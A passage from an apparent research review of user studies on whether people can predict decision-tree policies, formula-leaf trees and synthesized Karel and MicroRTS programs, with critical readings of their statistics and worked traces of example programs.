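Layout mattered to people about as much as size did. Piltaver and colleagues showed pairs of trees side by side and converted the answers to a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no preference. On average, people preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92 points. They preferred a coloured diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. The participants had been using the coloured diagrams throughout the survey, which probably exaggerated their preference for them. Still, policy papers often print trees as indented code, and a tree has the same number of nodes in either format, so node counts don't capture this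 difference.

Experiments disagree about which format people like best. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared the three formats on accuracy, answer time and confidence. Participants classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favored decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case, but all the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. Lage and colleagues cite an older study, of games, in which people preferred trees to tables, and another study in which people preferred ordinary trees to oblique ones.

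In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson had 50 students compare pairs of trees and rule sets. Piltaver and colleagues cite this study as evidence that complex models are less understandable, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be more understandable. Both may accurately describe different parts of the results, but citing the study doesn't by itself establish that people prefer small models.

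Ratings and performance did agree in some of these experiments. Lage and colleagues found that people rated questions as harder when they took longer, and suggested that ratings could sometimes replace timing. But they noted that online workers receive a fixed payment, so workers might like quick questions simply because they pay better by the hour. Piltaver and colleagues found the same close match between time and rated difficulty among unpaid participants, which makes the payment explanation less worrying. Both teams, however, asked for a rating right after each question, when people knew how long they had just spent on it. Someone who rates a program after only looking at it doesn't have that information.

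### A visible model can hide its own mistakes

A person can predict a model's output correctly and still not notice that the output is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each of an apartment's features by a weight, called a coefficient, and adds the results.

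Some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the model was presented. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for a new one, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

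In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, seeing the coefficients helped people predict the two-feature model but not the eight-feature one. Those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even the people who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, but the pattern reappeared in their second experiment, with 750 new people.

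Predicting the model's output better didn't lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it. Yet people who saw the simple, visible model followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. They reported more confidence in it in the first experiment, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but not in the second.

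The last apartment in each test was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, designed to expose a flaw in the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though seeing the bathroom coefficient could have helped them spot the error. The result held in a second experiment, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided all the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States.

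The other two experiments suggest that people overlooked the strange apartment because they were busy with the coefficients. In one, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. If inattention is the cause, a simple remedy is for the interface to flag unusual inputs or ask for the person's own judgement first.

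The effect doesn't extend to every mistake. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, how far people moved away from the prediction didn't differ significantly between the visible and hidden models. The clearest evidence comes from one invented apartment, which had no true price to compare the answers with. The participants were laypeople reading a sum, and a faulty rule such as "if there are three bathrooms, double the price" might be easier to notice than an error in a sum. But the experiments refute the assumption that errors are automatically easier to catch in a readable model.

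### From single answers to policies

The participants in all these studies answered isolated questions. Lage and colleagues told people that each question was about a different alien, so that they wouldn't carry anything over from the last one. But a policy acts repeatedly, and each action helps determine the next state. Suppose a reader predicted each action in a 200-step cart-pole episode with 97.6% accuracy, the figure for single classifications in the animal survey. If the errors were independent, the chance of predicting the whole episode correctly would be 0.976^200, or less than 1%. Real errors would cluster, because neighbouring states often lead to the same leaf, so the true chance could be much higher, but it can't be estimated from these studies.

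To work out which state comes next in an episode, a reader also needs knowledge that is not in the program, such as how a push changes the pole's spin. Slack and colleagues used variables named a, b and c, and Lage and colleagues used aliens, so that outside knowledge couldn't affect the answers. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the model, but it means the results describe readers who had everything they needed on the screen.

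The animal trees were also easier to read than most policies because all but one of their features were yes/no facts such as "has feathers", whereas a cart-pole policy compares decimals. Piltaver and colleagues recommend repeating the study in domains with more numeric features, and they warn against extending the results to much larger trees. Their largest tree had 11 leaves, while the distilled trees of Bastani and colleagues could have hundreds.

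None of the models contained a loop or kept memory between inputs, so readers never had to remember which line the program had reached or work out when a loop would stop. The extra seconds that Lage and colleagues measured for a rule or concept therefore can't be used to estimate how long someone would need for even the four-line Karel program.

Mistakes are also harder to recognize in a policy. The apartment with three bathrooms looks odd on its own, and a warning next to it was enough to help people. A cart-pole policy can choose a reasonable push in every state and keep the pole upright, but still let the cart drift off the end of the track. A reader who checks the policy one state at a time may find nothing wrong, because no single state needs to look unusual.

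## Can people predict what a tree policy will do?

Most experiments with policies use the same task as the classifier studies. People see a policy and a state, and work out the action. They did this faster with small trees than with small networks, and rated the trees as more readable. Fewer of these experiments test accuracy. In the largest one that does, people who read a tree made better predictions than people who read a description in words, but one of the descriptions got better ratings than the tree.

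### Tracing cart-pole policies by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network. Participants traced what each policy would do in five states, and the researchers timed each set of five predictions. After each set, participants rated the policy from 1 to 7 on statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow".

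Participants rated both the tree and the rule list higher than the network (t = 6.02 and 4.24, both p < 0.0001). They were also faster with the tree (z = −4.07) and the list (z = −5.23) than with the network (both p < 0.0001). Friedman's test, which ranks each participant's times on the three policies, gave a value of 26. The maximum for 15 people and three policies is 30, so most participants' times fell in the same order. Since everyone used all three policies, the t and z values also imply that the tree had the highest average rating and that participants tended to be fastest with the list. Silva and colleagues don't report whether the tree and the list differed significantly from each other.

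They tested ratings and times, but not whether the predictions were correct, so someone who misread the tree quickly and confidently would have counted as evidence in its favour.

The network was also much simpler than an ordinary deep network. It had no activation functions, the nonlinear steps that let a network compute more than weighted sums, and the researchers had reduced its weights to binary values to make the arithmetic less frustrating. According to the appendix, even the original network had no hidden layer, so it was closer to the linear MountainCar policy that Kohler and colleagues unfolded than to a deep network. After the study, participants saw the version with its real weights and consistently reported that they would have given up on it. The simplification probably made the gap in time smaller, but we can't tell from this study how large the gap is for a deep network.

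The tree and the list were also different policies. On cart-pole, the tree earned an average reward of 499.5 and the list earned 414.4. Any difference in reading time could therefore come from what the policies do as well as from how they are written.

### Four descriptions of one driving policy

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by presenting the same policy for driving a car on a simulated three-lane highway in four formats. Participants saw it as a tree diagram, a program of if-else statements, text, or "modified text" with simpler wording and indentation. The tree was from a collection built by online workers in an interface with room for 15 nodes, so it had at most seven tests.

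The 231 participants, also online workers, first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips, chose what the car would do next from five options, including "none of the above", and stated how confident they were. Next, they answered the same four questions again with one of the four descriptions in front of them, and then filled in a questionnaire about the description.

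This task was harder in one respect than tracing cart-pole policies, because participants had to watch a video and judge where the other cars were before they could apply a rule. They also had to predict a short sequence of actions instead of a single one.

Tambwekar and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. One was the number of correct answers, out of four, with the description. Another weighted each correct answer by the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The last was a change score: each answer counted as plus its confidence if right and minus its confidence if wrong, and the researchers subtracted the total without the description from the total with it. For instance, someone who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, both with confidence 0.6, gained 1.2 points. These were the significant differences, along with those for one of the ratings:

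| Measure | Comparison | Estimated difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 4) | Tree over text | 1.14 | < 0.01 |
| Correct answers (of 4) | Tree over modified text | 1.26 | < 0.001 |
| Weighted correct answers | Tree over text | 0.48 | < 0.01 |
| Weighted correct answers | Tree over modified text | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Change score | Tree over modified text | 2.52 | < 0.001 |
| Change score | Program over modified text | 1.41 | < 0.05 |
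| Rated usefulness | Modified text over tree | 29.1 | < 0.05 |
| Rated usefulness | Modified text over program | 47.6 | < 0.001 |

More than one extra correct answer out of four is a large advantage. But all the tests compare the descriptions with one another, and no group answered the questions twice without a description, so the results don't show how much a tree helps beyond watching the car. Some of the difference may come from descriptions that made people's predictions worse. One participant complained that the program made them "second guess" their initial choice.

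### Does a tree beat the same logic as code?

The tree and the program contain the same tests, so comparing them would show whether the diagram itself helps. Tambwekar and colleagues don't report this comparison for accuracy. On the change score, the tree's lead over modified text was 1.10 points larger than the program's. If the groups were about the same size, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.56. The difference would then be about two standard errors, which is borderline even before correcting for the number of comparisons. The study suggests that the diagram may be easier to apply than the code, but it doesn't establish this.

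The tree's advantage over text may also be limited to some readers. The regressions behind these figures let the effect of a format vary with experience in computer science, so the main estimates describe people at one level of experience instead of the average participant. For people with little experience, the regressions add 1.04 correct answers to the main estimate for text relative to the tree, and 1.01 to the estimate for modified text. If the main estimates describe experienced people, as this pattern suggests, the tree's advantage among inexperienced people was only about 0.1 correct answers over text and 0.25 over modified text.

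Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience in computer science, so on this reading the tree's large advantage applies to a minority of them. The reading is uncertain because it depends on how the researchers coded experience, but it makes sense of an apparent contradiction in the 2022 paper, which reports that trees led to the best predictions and also that inexperienced people predicted better with modified text than with trees. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) report the same estimates but write only that inexperienced people's "relative" scores improved with modified text, which fits the estimates better.

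The 2023 paper shouldn't count as a replication, because it analyses the same answers from the same 231 participants, with more detail on the questionnaire and its limitations. The two papers also differ on where the basic text comes from. According to the 2022 paper, it comes from a collection of trees and descriptions written by online workers. According to the 2023 paper, a template generates it from the tree. The difference matters because a template would include every condition, whereas a person describing their own tree might phrase some loosely.

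### Better ratings for the description that helped less

People who read modified text rated it as more useful than other people rated the tree or the program, even though the tree group made better predictions. The program was rated significantly harder to use than each of the other three formats (p < 0.001). The papers report no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text, so the conflict between ratings and accuracy is specific to usefulness.

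Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that people can apply a description successfully without valuing it more. In their discussion, they give p < 0.001 for the finding that people considered language more useful, but that value is for the comparison of modified text with the program. The comparison with the tree, which conflicts with the accuracy results, had p < 0.05, so the evidence for the conflict is weaker than they imply.

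The results also compare groups, because each participant saw only one format. No participant compared a tree with a text and chose the text. The results don't show whether the people who predicted worst gave the highest ratings. To find out, the researchers would have to compare each person's rating with that person's score.

The questionnaire may explain part of the gap. Tambwekar and Gombolay adapted its items from a survey about electronic services by replacing "e-service" with "explainable agent". Participants rated statements such as "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance". Someone could agree because they like the idea of getting plain-English explanations from a car, even if this explanation had not helped them.

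Other results also suggest that the ratings reflect more than readability. The opening video showed the car crashing in half of the conditions and reaching the finish line in the other half, though the same policy controlled the car in both. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the agent, but their predictions were no worse. The format had no significant effect on trust. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest this may be because people watching a simulation don't feel that anything is at stake. They also note that participants might have come to like a different format after using it for longer; the whole survey took 18 minutes on average.

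### Trees with formulas in their leaves

An ordinary tree chooses from a fixed list of actions, but many robots need numbers as outputs, such as how hard to brake. An *interpretable continuous control tree* (ICCT) computes these numbers with a short formula in each leaf. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced ICCTs but left a complete user study for future work. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) includes such a study.

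That paper prints an ICCT for landing a spacecraft. The tree follows one path when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the craft's angular velocity is positive. The leaf at the end of that path sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engine to 9.8 × angle − 0.5. At an angle of 0.1, the outputs are 0.41 and 0.48. To predict them, the reader makes a few comparisons and then does the kind of arithmetic that a very small linear policy requires.

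In the user study, 34 people computed the outputs of three driving policies for three inputs each. The policies were an ICCT drawn as a tree, an ICCT written as paragraphs, and a neural network. Each paragraph stated all the conditions on the path to one leaf, followed by that leaf's formula. Each output had two parts, acceleration and lane change, so the score for each policy was out of six.

People were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraphs (p < 0.001) and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The cart-pole study has no such test of accuracy. However, the main tests here include only the people assigned to a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, presumably about half of the 34 participants. Results followed a similar pattern in the other road environment, a ring road.

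In their I-94 driving experiments, the researchers trained networks with 46, 862 and 71,426 parameters, and ICCTs with 15 to 69. Nobody could work through the largest network by hand in an online survey, so participants presumably saw a small one. As in the cart-pole study, the finding is only that trees are easier to work through by hand than small networks.

The tree and the paragraphs didn't differ significantly in accuracy, time or ratings, unlike in the highway study. With so few participants, the ICCT study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The tasks may also explain the different results. The ICCT paragraphs listed every condition and participants received the inputs as numbers, so they had to do the same comparisons and sums with either format. On the simulated highway, readers first had to decide which conditions the video satisfied, and a diagram may make it easier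 to see which condition to check next.

Practice didn't help in the ICCT study. People were most accurate and fastest on their first input. The researchers suggest that participants got tired, or that the first inputs were easier because they came from early in the drive, when fewer cars were around. A picture of the traffic didn't help significantly either, and accuracy was slightly lower with it. That makes sense if people were calculating the policy's output, which they can do correctly without picturing what the car is doing.

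### Learning from examples instead of rules

People can also learn to predict an agent by watching it. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* with 147 online participants, who saw a sample of states and actions but no program. In one task, a simulated doctor chose among four treatments for a disguised version of HIV, based on six blood measurements. In the other, an agent moved between coloured tiles on a 9 × 9 grid. Participants then predicted the agent's action in nine new states.

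The researchers had two ideas about how people would generalize. Someone might look for a similar example and copy its action. Or they might infer what the agent wants and work out how it would get it. The researchers selected the examples with an algorithm based on one idea or the other. The results were:

| Task | Examples chosen for copying | Examples chosen for inferring goals | Random guessing |
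|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

People did better than chance but got most actions wrong. In the treatment task, 78% said they looked for similar examples, and the examples chosen for copying helped them significantly more (p < 0.001). On the grid, the choice of examples made no significant difference, but the 20 people who described inferring a goal, such as reaching a blue square, got 66% right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying.

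These percentages can't be compared with the results for trees, so they don't show that reading a tree works better than watching. The tasks were different, and Lage and colleagues picked the nine test states deliberately, partly to get an even mix of actions, so the states weren't typical. In the treatment task they were harder than average. A computer model that copied from well-chosen examples correctly predicted the action in 89% of all the remaining states but only 67% of the test states. On the grid the test states were easier than average, and the copying model's accuracy was 78% on them, compared with 63% on all the remaining states.

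The grid results do suggest that a tree leaves out the policy's goal. A cart-pole tree specifies when to push left, but not that the pole should stay upright. A reader who knows the goal can often guess the action without following the tests. This helps when the policy is good, but it could lead the reader to predict a sensible action in states where the policy takes a different one.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fits a small tree to an agent's behaviour and uses it to explain why the agent did or didn't take an action. Each explanation gives the relevant condition, the goal and a later action that the current one makes possible. For example, in the strategy game StarCraft II, the agent trains soldiers because it has too few, so that it can attack later, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

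The researchers tested the system on 90 people in three scenarios built with the game. In two of them, participants predicted the agent's next action, and in the third they chose their own next action to help it. Outcomes were better with the system's answers than with video alone or with an earlier type of explanation that left out the later action. This is evidence that an explanation can help people more than watching alone. But participants received answers to particular questions and never had to read the whole tree, so the study doesn't show that they could.

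Even someone who reads a tree perfectly can also predict the agent it was fitted to only as well as the tree does. The researchers allowed each tree only as many leaves as the agent had actions. In cart-pole, a tree with two leaves and a single test predicted 96.8% of the agent's actions. In LunarLander, a tree with four leaves predicted 72.8%, so someone who followed it perfectly would be wrong about the agent more than a quarter of the time. Removing the limit on size barely helped. This problem does not arise when the tree itself controls the agent, as it did in the cart-pole study.

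### Predicting a whole episode

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave participants each state. Someone predicting a whole episode has to work out the states too, so one mistake can make all the later predictions wrong.

Suppose a reader predicts 20 steps and has a 98% chance of getting each action right. If the reader sees the true state before every step, the expected number of mistakes is 0.4. If the reader has to work out each state, and every prediction after the first mistake is wrong, the expected number is about 3.7. Real predictions would fall in between, because a policy often brings the agent back on course after a small disturbance. The calculation also assumes that the reader knows exactly how each action changes the state.

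Someone can also get the actions wrong but the outcome right. A cart-pole policy often keeps the pole up by pushing left and right in turn. A reader who expects left, right, left, right when the policy goes right, left, right, left gets every action wrong, but may still correctly predict that the pole stays up.

Lage and colleagues found a similar separation in simulations with computer models in place of people. For each model, they measured how many actions it predicted correctly and how close the reward it earned came to the original agent's. In the treatment task, one model predicted relatively few actions correctly but earned nearly the same reward as the agent. In a small version of Pac-Man, the copying model predicted more actions correctly than the goal-inferring model, but both came about equally close to the agent's reward. Accuracy on single actions therefore can't be used to measure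 understanding of how well the agent will do.

People seem to think about agents in terms of sequences of actions as well. Before its system was built, *Distal Explanations* asked 30 people to explain the behaviour of StarCraft II agents in their own words. Most of the 240 explanations referred to a future action that depended on the current one. A path through a tree gives only conditions on the present state, so the reader has to work out the later actions.

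The highway study opens with two videos of the same policy, which crashes the car in one and brings it to the finish line in the other. Even a reader who could predict every lane change from the tree could not say how the drive would end without knowing what the other cars would do.

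## Can people understand programs written by a synthesizer?

None of the studies described so far included programs with loops, which a reader has to follow over time. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis tested such programs on 93 people in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*. Participants read programs written by an algorithm and picked the video that showed what each program does.

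Bashir and colleagues call this the first systematic evaluation of the interpretability of programmatic policies. That claim overlooks the experiments with tree policies, but it may well be true of synthesized programs with loops. They mainly wanted to check the LINT score, a metric that language models compute. In the master's thesis *LINT* (2024), Bashir presents an earlier version of the metric without a user study, but concedes that user studies should remain the "gold standard". According to Bashir's CV, the team submitted the new study to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Bashir's web page still lists it as under review.

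### Two languages and two groups of students

Five of the programs control Karel, the grid robot. Its language has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick one up) and five tests, which check for walls and markers. Programs combine these with "if", "while" and "repeat". Each program runs once, from top to bottom, and controls the robot for the whole episode.

Four of the five tasks come from Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. They chose programs with loops partly because a decision tree can't express repetition on its own, and they describe their results as "human-readable". Their system learned what programs look like from 50,000 examples generated at random from the grammar, so it didn't pick up any human programmer's style. Bashir and colleagues instead obtained their Karel programs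 by hill climbing, which makes small changes to a program and keeps those that increase the reward.

The other programs play MicroRTS, a simple two-player strategy game in which workers gather resources and put up buildings that train more units. The game reruns the whole program at every time step, and a loop in the program tries to give each of the player's units an order. The game skips any order a unit can't carry out, and once a unit has an order, later lines can't replace it. Bashir and colleagues picked two programs at random from 20 produced by self-play, in which the algorithm improves its programs by playing them against each other. They also made a padded version of each by adding *dead code*, lines that never change what the program does.

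Participants came from the mailing lists of two computing science departments in different countries. The 60 from one department worked with MicroRTS, and the 33 from the other worked with Karel. The average age was about 23 in both groups. On a scale from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), the MicroRTS group rated its programming experience at 1.78 on average and the Karel group at 2.68.

Participants first read a tutorial on the task and the language and answered review questions. The MicroRTS group also saw a worked example, because the MicroRTS language is less like ordinary programming languages. For each program, participants then rated its interpretability from 1 to 5 before choosing among videos of a robot or a match. The rating therefore reflects how the program looked to someone who had not yet tried to use it. In the animal and alien surveys, by contrast, people gave their ratings after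 answering a question.

### Ratings and video choices

| Program | Lines | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karel: StairClimber | 5 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Karel: Maze | 7 | 4.03 | 69% |
| Karel: FourCorners | 12 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Karel: Seeder | 13 | 2.53 | 66% |
| Karel: TopOff | 14 | 3.09 | 31% |
| MicroRTS: first program | 11 | 3.90 | 56% |
| MicroRTS: first program, padded | 23 | 3.40 | 49% |
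| MicroRTS: second program | 11 | 3.90 | 59% |
| MicroRTS: second program, padded | 23 | 3.19 | 40% |

(The averages fit 32 Karel and 63 MicroRTS respondents, not the 33 and 60 in the text. The discrepancy is too small to matter.)

Among the Karel programs, people rated StairClimber and Maze significantly higher than the other three. The programs ranked differently on the video answers. TopOff did significantly worse than all the others, though its rating was in the middle. Seeder had the lowest rating, but its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of StairClimber, which had the highest.

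Bashir and colleagues also sort the five programs into a "more interpretable" pair and a "less interpretable" trio, and report that the two groups differ significantly on both measures. If they sorted the programs after seeing the ratings, a difference in ratings was bound to appear. Much of the difference in accuracy comes from TopOff. The other two programs in the trio average 61%, against 72% for the pair.

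Whether 56% or 31% is a good score depends on how many videos people chose from, which Bashir and colleagues don't report. The table below counts a program as above chance if a 95% confidence interval around its score, recalculated here from the number of respondents, lies entirely above the score expected from guessing.

| Videos per question | Guessing gives | Karel programs above chance | MicroRTS programs above chance |
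|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | 33% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

The study would show that students usually understand something about these programs with four videos, but with two it would give no evidence that anyone understood the MicroRTS programs. TopOff isn't above chance in any row, and wouldn't be with five videos either.

Participants might score well above chance without reading the program. Some reported that they could easily rule out certain videos in the Seeder question, and Bashir and colleagues suggest this is one reason its accuracy was so much better than its rating. Someone might also assume that the program works and choose the video in which the robot succeeds. The study had no control group that saw the videos without the program, which would have shown how often such guesses are correct.

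### Tracing the Maze program

In the Maze task, the robot starts somewhere in a small maze and has to find a marker. This is the synthesized program, in simplified notation:

```
1   while no_marker_present:
2       if right_is_clear:
3           turn_right
4       else:
5           while not front_is_clear:
6               turn_left
7       move
```

Suppose the robot faces north, with walls ahead and to its right and an opening to its left. There is no marker, so line 1 lets it continue. The test in line 2 fails because of the wall on the right. Line 5 finds a wall ahead, so line 6 turns the robot left. It now faces the opening, the inner loop ends, and line 7 moves it forward. The program then returns to line 1.

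There are only two other cases. If the right is clear, the robot turns right and takes a step. If the right is blocked but the way ahead is clear, it goes straight on. So the whole program amounts to "follow the wall on your right until you find the marker", and a person who has heard only that sentence can predict nearly every step. (In an open space, where the right is always clear, the robot would walk round the same four cells forever. That can't happen in corridors one cell wide.)

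The program is easy to trace because each pass through the outer loop depends only on what the robot senses at that moment, so the reader doesn't have to remember earlier passes. It also helps that the robot never tries to walk into a wall, because line 7 comes right after the program has established that the cell ahead is free.

### Tracing the Seeder program

In the Seeder task, the robot starts on a random cell of an empty 8 × 8 grid and has to put a marker on every cell. The program is not quite twice as long:

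```
1   turn_left
2   while no_marker_present:
3       put_marker
4       repeat 10:
5           move
6       repeat 5:
7           while marker_present:
8               turn_left
9               move
10              turn_right
11          pick_marker
12  while front_is_clear:
13      turn_left
```

Suppose the robot stands in the bottom row and faces up after line 1. It puts down a marker. Lines 4 and 5 then specify ten moves, but there are only seven cells ahead. A reader can't tell from the program what the other three moves do, and Bashir and colleagues don't explain it in their description of the language, though their tutorial may have.

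A blocked move might do nothing. In that case, the robot stops in the top row and puts down a marker. Since it still faces the wall, the next ten moves have no effect. Lines 7 to 10 shift it one cell to the left, where it puts down another marker, and so on to the corner. There it gets stuck, because it keeps finding a marker at line 7 and hitting the wall at line 9. It has marked at most nine of the 64 cells.

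The other possibility is that a blocked move turns the robot around. Seven moves take it to the top, the eighth turns it, and the last two bring it down to row 6, counting from the bottom. It puts down a marker and makes another ten moves, which take it to the bottom and back up to row 5. It goes on to mark the rows in the order 1, 6, 5, 2, 8, 3, 4, 7, and then lands on row 1 again with the whole column full. At line 7 the robot finds a marker, lines 8 to 10 move it one column to the left, and the process starts over. When the robot reaches the left edge, the blocked move in line 9 turns it around, and it crosses the full columns until it finds an empty one, eventually filling the grid.

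The second rule is much more likely, since the search algorithm searched for programs that mark as many cells as possible. But nothing in the program's text suggests that ten moves will hit every row exactly once. The program works because of how the number ten relates to the column height of eight cells. On a 10 × 10 grid, the same program would mark only two cells in each column.

The rest of the program is misleading too. Line 11 appears to remove markers that the robot has just put down, but the robot reaches it only after the loop in line 7 has ended, when there's no marker to pick up. For the same reason, the test in line 2 always succeeds, the outer loop never ends, and lines 12 and 13 never run.

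The summary "it fills the grid one column at a time" describes only the result of all this. A listener couldn't tell from it which cell comes next, and a reader would have to work through something like the trace above to know that it's true. This may be why people gave Seeder the lowest rating. They could still have recognized its video from a few fragments, such as a robot that puts down a marker, moves several cells in a straight line and puts down another.

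TopOff has the opposite problem. The robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a 12 × 12 grid and has to add a second marker wherever it finds one in the bottom row. If it starts out facing along the row, nine of the program's 14 lines have no effect. They belong to two loops, one that runs while the right is clear and one that runs while the left is blocked. In the bottom row, the edge of the grid is always on the robot's right and open space is always on its left, so neither loop ever starts. The other five lines walk the robot along the row and add a marker to each one it finds.

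A reader who doesn't check those two conditions against the map will expect the robot to make detours and turn back on itself. Such a reader might naturally choose the wrong video with some confidence, which would fit a middling rating and an accuracy of 31%. The study didn't ask people why they chose a video, so this explanation is untested.

### Dead code in MicroRTS

The second MicroRTS program looks like a list of orders. Here it is with each order put into plain English:

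```
for each unit:
    train up to 6 Heavy units on the side facing the enemy
    train up to 4 Light units on the side facing the enemy
    build up to 3 Barracks below
    idle
    train up to 3 Workers on the left
for each unit:
    for each unit:
        harvest, using up to 15 Workers
    for each unit:
        move towards the weakest enemy
```

Each line makes sense by itself, which may explain the rating of 3.90, but the lines are harder to understand together. Bashir and colleagues describe "idle" as an order to stay put and attack any enemy that comes within range. If every worker and soldier without an order receives this one, and later lines can't replace it, then nobody ever harvests or advances, and the last five lines do nothing. If "idle" counts as an order only when an enemy is in range, the workers gather resources and the soldiers march on the enemy. These two readings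 would produce very different videos, and choosing between them requires the exact meaning of "idle", which isn't in the program.

The padded versions add 12 lines to each program. One addition tells workers to train Heavy units. Only a Barracks can do that, so the game skips the line. A reader who remembers which unit can do what will skip it as well, while one who doesn't may expect ten more Heavy units. (Bashir and colleagues write that they used their stronger level of padding, which they put at 35 lines, but the programs they print grow only from 11 lines to 23. The test was therefore milder than the text implies.)

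Padding lowered the ratings significantly, from 3.90 to 3.40 for the first program and from 3.90 to 3.19 for the second. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, the 2023 version of the work, assumed that padded programs are less interpretable but did not ask any readers. These ratings support that assumption.

Accuracy fell too, but not significantly. The number of correct answers went from 35 to 31 out of 63 for the first program, and from 37 to 25 for the second. The second drop would be serious if real, and with so few answers, the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. Everyone also saw both versions of each program, in random order. People who recognized the original inside the padded version could have reused what they had already worked out, which would have hidden some of the harm. These results therefore don't show that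 dead code bothers readers without misleading them.

### Does length predict the ratings?

Within each language, longer programs tended to get lower ratings. The two shortest Karel programs got the two highest ratings, and the padded MicroRTS programs got lower ratings than the originals. However, people rated TopOff, the longest Karel program, slightly above FourCorners and Seeder, although neither difference was significant.

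The pattern does not hold across languages. The first padded MicroRTS program has 23 lines and a rating of 3.40, while FourCorners has 12 lines and a rating of 2.94. Both padded programs have higher ratings than any of the three longer Karel programs. A line of MicroRTS is usually an order that makes some sense on its own, whereas the effect of a line of Karel depends on where the previous lines left the robot. But different people rated the two languages, in different countries and with different amounts of programming experience, and each group saw programs in only one language, so a 3 from one group may not mean the same as a 3 from the other.

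Bashir and colleagues list the lines, loops and conditions of 15 programs next to the programs' ratings and conclude that none of these counts captures interpretability. Among the six programs written in C, a general-purpose language, the longer ones are the readable ones. Three are ordinary solutions to small problems, such as sorting the letters of a word, and have 11 to 18 lines. The other three solve the same problems in 4 to 9 lines but are winning entries from a contest for unreadable code.

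However, nobody rated the C programs. Bashir and colleagues assigned a score of 1 to the ordinary ones and 0 to the contest entries, whereas the other scores in the list are averages on a scale from 1 to 5. Hardly anyone would dispute that the contest entries are harder to read, and they show that squeezing a program into fewer lines can make it less readable. But they were written to confuse readers, which a synthesizer has no reason to do, so they're weak evidence about how well length measures the readability of synthesized policies.

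The list also wrongly gives Seeder the same entries as FourCorners. It reports 12 lines and two "if" statements, but the Seeder program has 13 lines and no "if". Correcting this slightly strengthens the link between length and ratings in Karel. With only five programs, though, the effect of length can't be separated from the other differences between them. Each Karel program solves a different task, and the longer ones also have more loops.

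For the same reason, the study can't show whether the synthesizer caused the low ratings. A person would probably fill a grid with two nested loops, one along the row and one from row to row, and a reader might find that much easier to follow than Seeder. Or the task may be hard to follow in Karel, whoever writes the program. To find out, researchers would have to show people a synthesized program and a handwritten one that solve the same task, but these participants read only programs written by an algorithm.

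## When is a program no easier to inspect than a neural network?

Lipton argues that a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, and he extends the argument to unwieldy rule lists and linear models with many inputs. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) makes the same point with two extreme cases, a system with too many rules, which isn't simulatable, and a perceptron, a network with a single unit, which is. Both challenge the case for policy programs, which assumes that a neural network is harder to read.

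Lipton did not say how large a model has to be before his argument applies, and he gave no data from readers. A worked example gives a rough size for a tree.

### Two controllers for a lander

In LunarLander, the state has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the craft's angle, its rotation speed, and whether each leg touches the ground. In one version, the policy chooses among four actions. For their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues trained both networks with two hidden layers of four units each and trees of up to 128 nodes on this task.

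A hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it's positive and 0 otherwise (a ReLU). The network has 76 parameters: 4 × 8 = 32 weights in the first layer, 16 in the second, 16 for the scores of the four actions, and 12 constants. To find one action, a reader does 64 multiplications and 64 additions, checks the sign of eight totals, and picks the largest of four scores.

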